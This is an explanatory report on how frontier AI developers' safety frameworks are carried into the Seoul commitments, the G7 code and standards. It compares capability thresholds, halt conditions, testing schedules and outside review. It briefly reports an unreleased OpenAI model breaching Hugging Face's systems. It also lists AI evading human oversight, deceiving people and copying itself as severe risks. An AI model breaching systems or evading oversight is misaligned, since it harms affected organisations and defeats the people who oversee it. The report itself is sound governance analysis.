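# How company AI safety frameworks are translated into international voluntary standards and principles

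## What company safety frameworks contain, and the kinds of public text they are turned into

A company safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its most advanced models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. These policies cover frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and leave most everyday harms to other rules. They focus on a few extreme dangers, chiefly help with biological and chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development or escapes human control.

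A company writes its own safety framework, can change it, and mostly judges for itself whether it has complied. Since 2023, governments, standards bodies and foundations have written voluntary texts that cover the same subjects but are each meant for many companies. These texts range from keeping most of what the company frameworks contain to keeping very little.

### How the form arose

The idea of a company safety framework took shape in 2023 at METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author worked on the idea with METR that year, describes the original goal as putting pressure on developers. If a company had said publicly that training a model with a certain ability was unsafe without certain safeguards, it would have a reason to build those safeguards quickly. Anthropic published the first such policy in September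 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. OpenAI followed late that year with a beta version of its own. The earliest version listed on Google DeepMind's policy page, *The Frontier Safety Framework*, dates from May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies pledged at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all three companies, describes the shared logic as "if-then": if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must add certain safeguards before going further. This approach suits dangers that have not yet appeared, because the developer can decide in advance what will trigger heavy safeguards without having to add them years too early. Two thresholds apply in sequence. A model crosses the first if it could enable extreme harm without safeguards. The second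 is a judgement, made once the safeguards are in place, about whether the remaining risk is low enough to deploy the model or train it further.

### Nine common elements

Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, when METR last compared them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) breaks them down into nine elements and records which policies contain each. The "weights" in the second row are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

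| Element | What the developer sets out | Policies with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities that would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Security of model weights | Protection against theft of the model | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Limits on access and on the model's behaviour that block dangerous uses | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will hold back or withdraw a model | 9 |
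| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building a model | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | Testing that draws out everything the model can do | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | When tests fall due | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight of the policy | 12 |
| Updating | How and when the policy changes | 12 |

Every company commits to safeguards, some oversight and a way of revising its framework. Fewer make commitments that could stop a product launch or a training run. The rarest element is full elicitation, which means testing for everything a model can be made to do. This matters because if a determined criminal could get more out of a model than the testers did, the model can pass a test it should fail.

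The counts show whether a framework includes an element, not how strong that element is. Cohere's framework, for instance, is among the twelve with deployment mitigations, but it covers risks such as malware, insecure code and discriminatory outputs, which fall well short of catastrophe. The counts are also dated, because METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since rewritten.

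Four parts of these policies can require a developer to act against its commercial interest: the capability threshold, the condition for halting deployment or development, the timing of evaluations, and the external check. These are the parts to trace in the public texts.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a description of a dangerous ability with safeguards attached to it. Three developers describe roughly the same ability, helping someone develop a biological weapon, in three different ways.

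- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has its threshold at the ability to significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them, where the weapons have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". This is version 3.4, in force since July 2026 and still the newest on the list that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 December.
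- In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) the threshold called High is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. Counterfactual here means in comparison with what the same people could do with the tools of 2021.
- In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, the "critical capability level" is uplift (added ability) for "low to medium resourced actors" that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

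The choice of baseline can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic has a second, higher threshold for novel weapons, and its baseline is a world that had only the best AI models of 2023. Help that any good chatbot of 2023 could give therefore counts towards OpenAI's threshold but not towards Anthropic's higher one.

No developer sets a test score that alone decides whether a model meets these descriptions. OpenAI sets "indicative" scores for its automated tests in advance, but its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. The thresholds for AI that automates AI research do include numbers. Anthropic's is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubled in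 speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. OpenAI's top threshold in this area is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Outsiders would struggle to check either threshold because the companies hold the evidence.

The companies also change their thresholds. Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, conceding that it "has proven difficult to operationalize", and revised its threshold for novel weapons in between. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025 and demoted nuclear and radiological weapons to a category for further research. Even legislation can leave the choice of thresholds to developers. California's Senate Bill 53, in the wording METR reproduces, requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds but doesn't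 specify what the thresholds must be.

### Halt conditions

A halt condition is a stated circumstance in which a developer will not train, deploy or keep running a model. OpenAI's wording is the bluntest: it will not deploy a model at the High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The level above High is Critical, which a model reaches in biology if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the engineering of a biological threat without human intervention. At that level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Because OpenAI writes that standard, it also decides when the halt ends.

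This clause got something like a real test in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Some work on Astra continued in environments that met the strictest security rules, while many other workloads were still waiting to be moved there.

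That halt is real and costly, but partial. OpenAI said it needed the time to meet its own standards for monitoring, alignment and security, and did not invoke the halt clause. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model the company had placed at the Critical level. The framework is now under revision. Axios noted that most of it dates from 2023.

Since rewriting its framework in February 2026, Anthropic has promised to delay in only two situations. Both concern a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own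 precautions are at least as good as theirs. It may be more likely that rivals are close behind and some of them are careless. Anthropic promises no delay in that case, though it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the two promises do not cover. Crossing the biological threshold does not trigger a halt either; at that point, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections.

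Google DeepMind's policy sets conditions for deployment and further training but does not explicitly order a stop. Once a model reaches a critical level for misuse, the company will deploy it externally only after an internal governance body finds the remaining risk acceptable. Further training does not depend on those deployment safeguards, but it can continue only if the model's weights have the recommended level of protection or a level the company "otherwise" judges adequate, for example because it matches what others apply to similar models.

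All three frameworks allow the company to take its rivals' actions into account. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them, but only if doing so does not meaningfully raise overall risk, OpenAI announces the change, and it stays more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind may treat the weak safeguards on other companies' public models as a reason why its own release adds little danger. One argument for this, which Anthropic makes, is that if only the careful developers stop, those with the weakest protections set the pace. The Frontier Model Forum also identifies a drawback, which it calls "risk creep". When each company measures only the risk it adds to what is already available, the total can rise step by step without anyone crossing a threshold.

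### Evaluation timing

A threshold is useful only if someone tests for it in time. One approach is to tie tests to the model's growth. From October 2024, Anthropic required a comprehensive assessment at every fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that combines the computing power used in training with gains in efficiency, or after six months' worth of improvements made after the main training run. Anthropic had lengthened this interval from three months because teams were putting the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

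The current version does not include the fourfold trigger. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its deployed models and some internal ones. Between reports, it publishes an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It also publishes one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. None of these publication deadlines requires a test at a fixed point during training.

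The other two developers tie testing mainly to release. OpenAI runs its automated tests on every covered model before deployment, including major AI agents used only inside the company. During development, it also tests a checkpoint if its forecasts suggest the model could already pose a severe risk. Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment. It reassesses a later version if that version is materially more capable and the company believes the gain could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. It may skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers.

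Testing before release made sense when the danger was what the public might do with a model. It fits less well when the model can do damage from inside the laboratory, as the Hugging Face breach showed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still working on a framework to codify this.

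### External checks

Commitments to external checks, meaning testing, audit or review by someone outside the developer, are the most loosely worded. If OpenAI decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing, it will work with third parties to evaluate the model's dangerous abilities "when available and feasible". Google DeepMind qualifies its commitment with "where required or appropriate".

Anthropic is more specific and separates two kinds of outside review. About once a year, it commissions a review of whether it followed its own main procedures, which covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". It will "work toward" outside review of the quality of its risk assessments. This second kind of review becomes mandatory when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust,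 a body whose role is to hold the company to its public mission, can also request one. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete text and may publish criticism as long as they reveal no confidential information.

Even so, no reviewer has a veto. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also make final decisions internally.

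### Principle sets, codes and standards

Public texts have already begun to shape what companies write. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to show how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code of practice, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The new document's risk tiers include one for harmful manipulation, which is closely related to the persuasion risk that OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier. A public text can therefore add to a company's list of risks as well as shorten it, and how far it can do either depends largely on the kind of text.

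A principle set is a short list of values or aims. Governments write principle sets together in bodies such as the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Foundations, companies and groups of experts also write them. A principle might be that AI should remain under human control. It specifies no procedure or test of compliance, so an auditor would have nothing to check, and a company can endorse it without changing anything it does.

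A code of conduct or practice lists actions that a signatory commits to take, typically using the verb "will". Governments may draft one among themselves, as the G7 countries did in 2023, or a public authority may appoint experts to draft one in consultation with companies and others, as the European Commission did for the EU code. In the passage that METR quotes, the EU code commits signatories to define measurable risk tiers for each risk, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Some codes rely on the company's own public reports to show compliance, but if a regulator backs the code, it can supervise compliance itself.

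The best known standards are those of ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, which works on AI jointly with the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. National standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain, nominate experts to a committee that drafts the standard, and the national bodies then vote on it. Many of the experts work for companies with an interest in the outcome. Use of the finished standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

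ISO and the IEC give three verbs fixed meanings. "Shall" marks a requirement, which an organisation must meet to claim that it conforms to the standard. "Should" marks a recommendation, which an organisation may decline and still conform. "May" marks a permission. A developer that skips testing therefore fails a standard that says it "shall test the model before deployment", but could still conform if the verb were "should" or "may". "Shall" has a different force in a statute such as Senate Bill 53, which binds every developer within its scope, whether or not the developer asked to conform.

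A guidance standard, such as ISO's general standard on risk management, consists of recommendations, so organisations cannot be certified against it. A management-system standard contains requirements for how an organisation runs its processes. The organisation must have a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. The standard does not limit what the organisation's products may do. For example, an AI developer could meet a requirement to define which risks it accepts even if it accepts large ones.

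Checking whether an organisation meets a standard is called conformity assessment. The organisation can assess itself and declare the result, a customer can assess it, or an independent certification body can send auditors and issue a certificate. ISO writes standards but does not certify organisations. In many countries, a national accreditation body supervises the certification bodies. Company frameworks mostly lack this routine oversight of whoever does the checking. Even with this oversight, auditors can only check for what the standard requires.

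### An invented clause and four questions

A single example makes the texts easier to compare. The following clause is invented; no developer has published it.

A company safety framework might include a clause like this invented one: "We will test every frontier model before deployment and each time training compute increases fourfold. If a model gives a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon, we will not deploy it until outside testers confirm that the safeguards work. If we cannot secure the model's weights, we will stop training."

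Most of the passage has precedents in real company policies. The fourfold interval resembles Anthropic's 2024 rule, OpenAI's High threshold also refers to novices, and the last sentence is a blunter version of Google DeepMind's security condition. None of the three companies' current policies gives outside testers the power to delay a deployment.

Four questions apply to this clause and to every public text that covers the same ground:

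1. **Who sets the threshold?** Here the developer does, and it names an ability (substantial help towards a biological weapon) and a user (a novice).
2. **What forces a halt?** Unconfirmed safeguards block deployment, and insecure weights stop training.
3. **When is testing due?** Before deployment and at each fourfold rise in training compute, so that a model still in the laboratory does not escape it.
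4. **Who checks?** Outside testers check the safeguards. Nobody outside checks whether the developer ran the earlier tests on time, or whether the weights are in fact secure.

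## The Seoul commitments of 2024: company policies become a shared pledge

Governments took up the company safety framework within weeks of its first appearance in September 2023. Britain encouraged the leading developers to publish their safety policies before the first international AI Safety Summit, which it hosted at Bletchley Park. To accompany those policies, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to what they could contain, on 27 October, five days before the summit opened.

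### Responsible capability scaling

Six of the guide's nine processes come from promises that many leading companies made in July 2023, including promises on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and protecting model weights. The first process on the list, "responsible capability scaling", is newer, and its name differs by one word from that of Anthropic's policy.

A developer that adopts it assesses the risks of a model before building or releasing it, and sets thresholds in advance for when risk would be too high. At each threshold, the developer commits to continue only if specific mitigations are in place, and then reassesses the remaining risk. It also prepares to pause, for instance by warning customers that it may have to cut their access.

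The recommendations so far follow the if-then logic of the company frameworks, but on several points the officials recommended more than most company policies contain even now. They wanted thresholds so concrete that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met one. They acknowledged that the science of testing could not yet supply a reliable set of such observations, and suggested filling the gap with expert forecasts and surprising results from exploratory tests. They also suggested a lower "buffer" threshold, so that a developer starts to act before its model reaches the level that worries it. They recommended testing the model's predecessors before training begins, then testing the model at checkpoints during training and at regular intervals after release.

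Under the advice on external checks, outside evaluators would get enough time, a version of the model without its safety mitigations, and the ability to fine-tune it (train it further). They need to see how the model behaves without safeguards because anyone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards. Evaluators could discuss their results, except for trade secrets and dangerous information. Before starting a training run, the developer would describe the model to the relevant government authority and explain why it considered the run acceptable. It would report again when the model met a threshold and before deployment.

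The guide was not binding. The officials called it a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies and left each to choose from it. That probably made it easier to be specific, since nobody had to agree to the whole guide, whereas the next text needed signatures.

### What the companies signed

By 21 May 2024, when the AI Seoul Summit opened, the British and South Korean governments had signatures from sixteen companies on a set of AI safety commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an archive of policy documents, lists Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Zhipu of China, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Mistral of France among the signatories. Each company promised to publish its own safety framework by the next summit, in Paris. The text sets out the commitments in eight numbered paragraphs.

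| Paragraph | What the company undertakes | Room it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks across the model's life, including before deployment | Assessment before and during training only "as appropriate" |
| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk and check whether a model has breached them | The company picks the thresholds; governments contribute "as appropriate" |
| III | Explain how it will choose and apply mitigations, including security for unreleased weights | No level of security specified |
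| IV | Set out what it will do at a threshold and, "in the extreme", not develop or deploy the model | The company assesses the remaining risk |
| V | Keep investing in its ability to do all this | No amount or deadline |
| VI | Assign roles, responsibilities and resources inside the company | No outside oversight |
| VII | Report publicly on how it is carrying out paragraphs I to VI | It may hold back what would increase risk, or sensitive commercial information if disclosure would cost more than it is worth to society |
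| VIII | Explain what part outsiders play in assessing its risks and its compliance | "How, if at all" |

The main verb in the Seoul commitments is "will", so they are a code of conduct rather than a set of principles. Much of the detail, however, uses "should".

Most company frameworks set thresholds by what a model can do, whereas paragraph II sets them at the point where a severe risk, "unless adequately mitigated", becomes intolerable. The company may define that point by the model's abilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or "other relevant risk factors". Two developers with equally dangerous models could therefore set very different thresholds and both comply. The British test of agreement between observers is reflected only in a sentence at the end, "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", which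 doesn't specify who should make the assessment.

The provision on halting development became stronger. It was optional in the 2023 guide, but paragraph IV makes it a commitment. A company will continue to develop and deploy a model only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below its thresholds. If mitigations "cannot be applied" to keep the risk there, it will not develop or deploy the model at all. The EU's code of practice turned this commitment into a "do not proceed" rule a year later. Paragraph IV makes no exception for what competitors do, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all allow for that in their own policies. The word "cannot" weakens the commitment, because a developer that expects its safeguards to be good enough next month does not yet have to stop, and the developer itself judges whether mitigations can be applied.

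The companies also state in the preamble that their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", may evolve, and that they will publish their reasons when this happens. Read literally, this allows them to change any of the commitments, including the commitment to halt.

External checks were weakened the most between London and Seoul. A company can satisfy paragraph VIII by explaining that nobody outside is involved. The signatories affirm elsewhere that they will carry out current best practices, including "internal and external red-teaming", but the commitments omit the earlier provisions on testers' time, access and freedom to publish, as well as the report to government before training starts. Companies "should" share details too sensitive for publication with their home governments, again as appropriate.

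### The invented clause under the Seoul text

The Seoul commitments fully keep only one demand from the previous section's invented clause, the test before deployment. They replace the test at every fourfold rise in training compute with assessment during training "as appropriate", which a company could meet with one check, or with none if it judged none appropriate. The threshold need not mention biological weapons or novices. The company should give specific examples of situations that would pose intolerable risk, but it chooses those examples itself.

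The bar on deployment remains, but the company lifts it based on its own assessment, without the outside testers. The company has to describe its security controls for the weights, but it has to stop only if it has included theft among the risks that its thresholds measure. The corresponding passage in a framework that complied with Seoul, also invented, could read: "We will assess each frontier model before deployment, and during training where appropriate. If we conclude that our safeguards cannot keep its risks below the level we have defined as intolerable, we will not develop or deploy it."

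### The thresholds that governments were to share

A company that sets its own risk threshold can set it anywhere, so the governments at Seoul sought shared ones. On 22 May, the day after the companies' announcement, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop them, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They would work out proposals with companies, academics and civil society in time for the Paris summit. China took part in the talks but did not sign the agreement.

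The ministers were more specific than the companies about which risks count as severe. They named meaningful help to non-state actors in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, and a model's ability "to evade human oversight", whether through deception or by copying itself and adapting on its own. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said companies would set "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models" and countries would work together to determine where risks become severe.

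The next two summits left the Seoul commitments in place but did not build on their risk thresholds or on the pledge to halt work on a model whose risks could not be kept below them. The Paris summit of February 2025 produced a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which noted the voluntary commitments of the earlier summits but set no thresholds. The United States and Britain declined to sign it. The New Delhi declaration, a year later, dealt mainly with spreading the benefits of AI and also contained no shared threshold or halt. Some leading companies made new voluntary commitments in New Delhi, but these concerned data on how people use AI and the testing of models in more languages.

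In its February 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic was still urging countries that regulate frontier AI to harmonise their rules, "including standards of evidence", to avoid a race to the bottom.

### Who published, and how the frameworks scored

The companies' half of the plan did produce safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs when the Seoul summit ended, and several others, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published theirs in February 2025 as the Paris deadline arrived. More organisations had also joined the commitments by 7 February 2025, when the UK government last updated its page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The reference site Longterm Wiki gives a total of 20.

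Twelve companies had published frameworks by the time Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, assessed them for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. Ten of the twelve were original signatories; Magic and NVIDIA signed later. The study lists six companies that had promised a framework but not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung Electronics, both original signatories, are on neither list.

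METR's comparison of the same twelve companies recorded which elements each policy contains. Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how firm and specific the commitments are. They took 65 criteria from a risk-management scheme that Campos, a co-author of the study, had earlier helped to adapt from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process. The researchers scored each company on each criterion from 0 to 100%, with "we will" scoring higher than "we may consider", and supported each of the 780 scores with a quotation and a reason.

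Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best provision among the twelve companies for each criterion would have scored 51%.

The percentages need careful interpretation. The benchmark is what a mature industry might do after decades of accidents, and the researchers call it aspirational. They read only the frameworks, so a company with good safety practices but a thin framework scores badly. They also scored whether a commitment exists, not whether it is well designed, so a company can score well for a threshold set far too high. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. The study assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which has since been replaced.

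Even so, the low scores are informative, because the weakest of the four headings was analysis and evaluation, which covers the subjects of paragraphs II and IV. The median there was 17%, and even the best provisions combined scored only 28%. No company stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. The figures that companies did give were far apart. xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The two definitions serve different purposes in their policies, but they show how widely the meaning of "intolerable" can vary when each company defines it alone.

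Halting did little better, although every signatory had promised in Seoul not to proceed in the extreme case. Four companies scored 50% for a policy of stopping until safeguards suffice, and the other eight scored 25% or less. Even the four had gaps:

- OpenAI promised to halt development at its Critical level and did not address withdrawing a model already in use.
- Anthropic promised to pause training but was vaguer about deployment.
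- Meta would stop only if a model could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a danger that other tools already pose would not count.
- xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks were "material and unjustifiable".

Only Anthropic and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored highly for saying how often they would test, while seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. Naver's rule was to test every three months or when performance rose sixfold. All twelve scored zero for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. Almost none had a process for finding kinds of risk that were not already on the list.

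xAI is the clearest case of a threshold that gave way. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft, and it did so without the usual published report on the model, although it had committed to sharing test results. The final framework came out in August 2025, six months after the Paris deadline, and the thresholds were gone. Stelling and colleagues do not show that the one caused the other. But nothing in the Seoul text would have prevented it, because a company may revise its thresholds at will so long as it explains itself in public.

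### Anthropic rewrites its pause

Anthropic, which had published the first framework, made the most consequential revision. Its original policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and, according to GovAI, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes wording under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaces safety.

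That promise already had a loophole by version 2.2. Stelling and colleagues note that if another developer had reached the same dangerous abilities without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", reasoning that its own model would add little risk.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in force from 24 February 2026, built the loophole into its structure. For each capability threshold, one column lists what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and a second lists what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic writes of the measures in the second column that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

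The columns differ widely in the row on novel chemical and biological weapons. In the industry column, a developer should make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to reliably get round the model's safeguards or do catastrophic harm with stolen weights. In its own column, Anthropic promised policy recommendations for governments and protections at least as strong as its existing ones against simpler weapons, extended to more kinds of use. The old policy would have made further progress depend on meeting the required standard, whereas under the new one Anthropic may continue and report on the gap in its Risk Reports.

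The two promises to delay described in the previous section still apply, and both depend on evidence about competitors. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve any decision to go ahead that rests largely on the argument that other companies' models pose the danger anyway.

Anthropic gave other reasons for the change besides the fear that careful developers would fall behind careless ones. It had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed its thresholds. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also released before such studies finish. Uncertain results make it hard to persuade governments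 and rivals to act, and politics had in any case turned towards competitiveness and growth.

The other consideration was that Anthropic doubted anyone could meet the higher levels of safeguards alone, though it had managed the third level by itself. It cited the research institute RAND's top standard for protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers, which is "currently not possible" to meet and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its commitment to pause by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always meet them, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

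In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken a promise, and that some now regard safety commitments from any AI laboratory as worthless. Thezvi also asked why any other company should make this commitment if Anthropic can't.

Anthropic's own account partly supports the critics. The company says it built the safeguards it switched on in May 2025 because its old policy required them for launching a model. The new goals are public, and Anthropic will grade itself on them, but it describes them as "nonbinding". If the safeguards were built because they were required, the company has given up the part of the policy that was effective. In Anthropic's favour, it made the change openly and in advance, writing that the situation it feared, in which one developer stops and the rest continue, "has not yet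 arisen". Waiting until a pause was required and then finding a reason to skip it would have done more damage to the idea of committing to pause.

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, even if the policy does not require it. Critics, who never disputed that freedom, complain that outsiders can no longer hold the company to a commitment to pause.

It is hard to say whether version 3.0 is consistent with the Seoul commitments. Paragraph IV has no exception for rivals' behaviour, and on a plain reading Anthropic's new policy falls short of it. Anthropic could answer that a signatory may define "intolerable" by any relevant factor, including what other models already make possible. It could also answer that it changed its approach and published its reasons, as the preamble allows. The Seoul text does not specify who decides whether a signatory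 has complied.

### A delay that no threshold triggered

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic did hold back a model. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company had delayed the start of pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said the company would use the time to protect the new model's weights better and improve its alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

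Amodei said Anthropic delayed training its latest AI model "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). No incident prompted the delay. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that it met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, but its policy does not require a delay for crossing that threshold alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents the company's recent measures as voluntary first steps towards a law he would like Congress to pass.

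This makes it different from a halt condition. Readers of the policy could not have predicted the delay and cannot tell when it should end. OpenAI's pause in the summer at least had an outside cause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to stop training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, had already raised the general objection in September, telling Fortune (2026) that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

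Even so, the delay was a setback for Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic accepted this setback nine months after it had narrowed its promise to pause, so the company could still stop under a weaker clause. However, the decision depended on its leaders' judgement at the time, and competitors had no stated condition to match.

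Amodei still regards a general pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". But according to Ortutay, the laws he proposes include one "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security have improved to match. Sixteen companies promised something similar in paragraph IV, although the law would bind every developer at once.

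## The G7 code of conduct and the OECD's reporting questionnaire

The G7 agreed on a code of conduct for the same developers seven months before the Seoul summit. The G7 is a group of seven large democracies (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States), and the European Union takes part in its meetings. Its governments started work on AI at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023. In October, G7 leaders welcomed a short set of guiding principles and the longer *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which sets out actions for following the principles.

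The code draws little on company safety frameworks, because Anthropic had only just published the first one when the code came out in October 2023. It draws more on the promises that leading American developers made at the White House that July. *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, a statement by the developer Inflection AI, described the code as building on those promises and extending them beyond the United States.

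### The eleven actions

The right-hand column of this table gives the nearest match among the nine elements that METR found in company frameworks.

| Action | What a developer should do | Nearest element in company frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and during deployment, including by testing | Evaluations; deployment mitigations |
| 2 | Find and fix vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release | Deployment mitigations |
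| 3 | Publish each significant new system's capabilities, limits and test results | Accountability |
| 4 | Share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments and researchers | Accountability |
| 5 | Adopt and disclose risk management policies | Accountability; updating |
| 6 | Secure model weights, servers and data, including against insiders | Security of model weights |
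| 7 | Help users identify AI-generated content, for example by watermarking | None |
| 8 | Prioritise research on safety and on risks to society | None |
| 9 | Prioritise AI that addresses problems such as climate change, health and education | None |
| 10 | Help develop and adopt international technical standards | None |
| 11 | Manage training data and protect personal data and intellectual property | None |

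Almost half of the actions therefore cover matters that company frameworks leave to other policies. The code also adds human rights and democratic values, which appear in the preamble, the list of risks to test for and the list of research priorities. A developer's own safety framework would give it no reason to label synthetic images or check a model for discrimination.

The code's wording is looser than that of the Seoul commitments. The Seoul signatories wrote that they "will" do things, whereas most sentences in the code use "should" or "are encouraged to". Where the code does use "commit", a qualification often follows, as in "commit to devote attention to the following risks as appropriate".

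### Thresholds, halts, timing and outside testers

Those "following risks" are the closest the code comes to a capability threshold. Three of the seven also appear in company frameworks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capabilities; and models that copy themselves or train other models. The weapons entry refers to systems that "lower barriers to entry, including for non-state actors", which is much the same concern as OpenAI's about novices. But the code sets no threshold for any of the seven. Under the code, testing should seek to ensure that systems "do not pose unreasonable risks", and each developer decides what is unreasonable.

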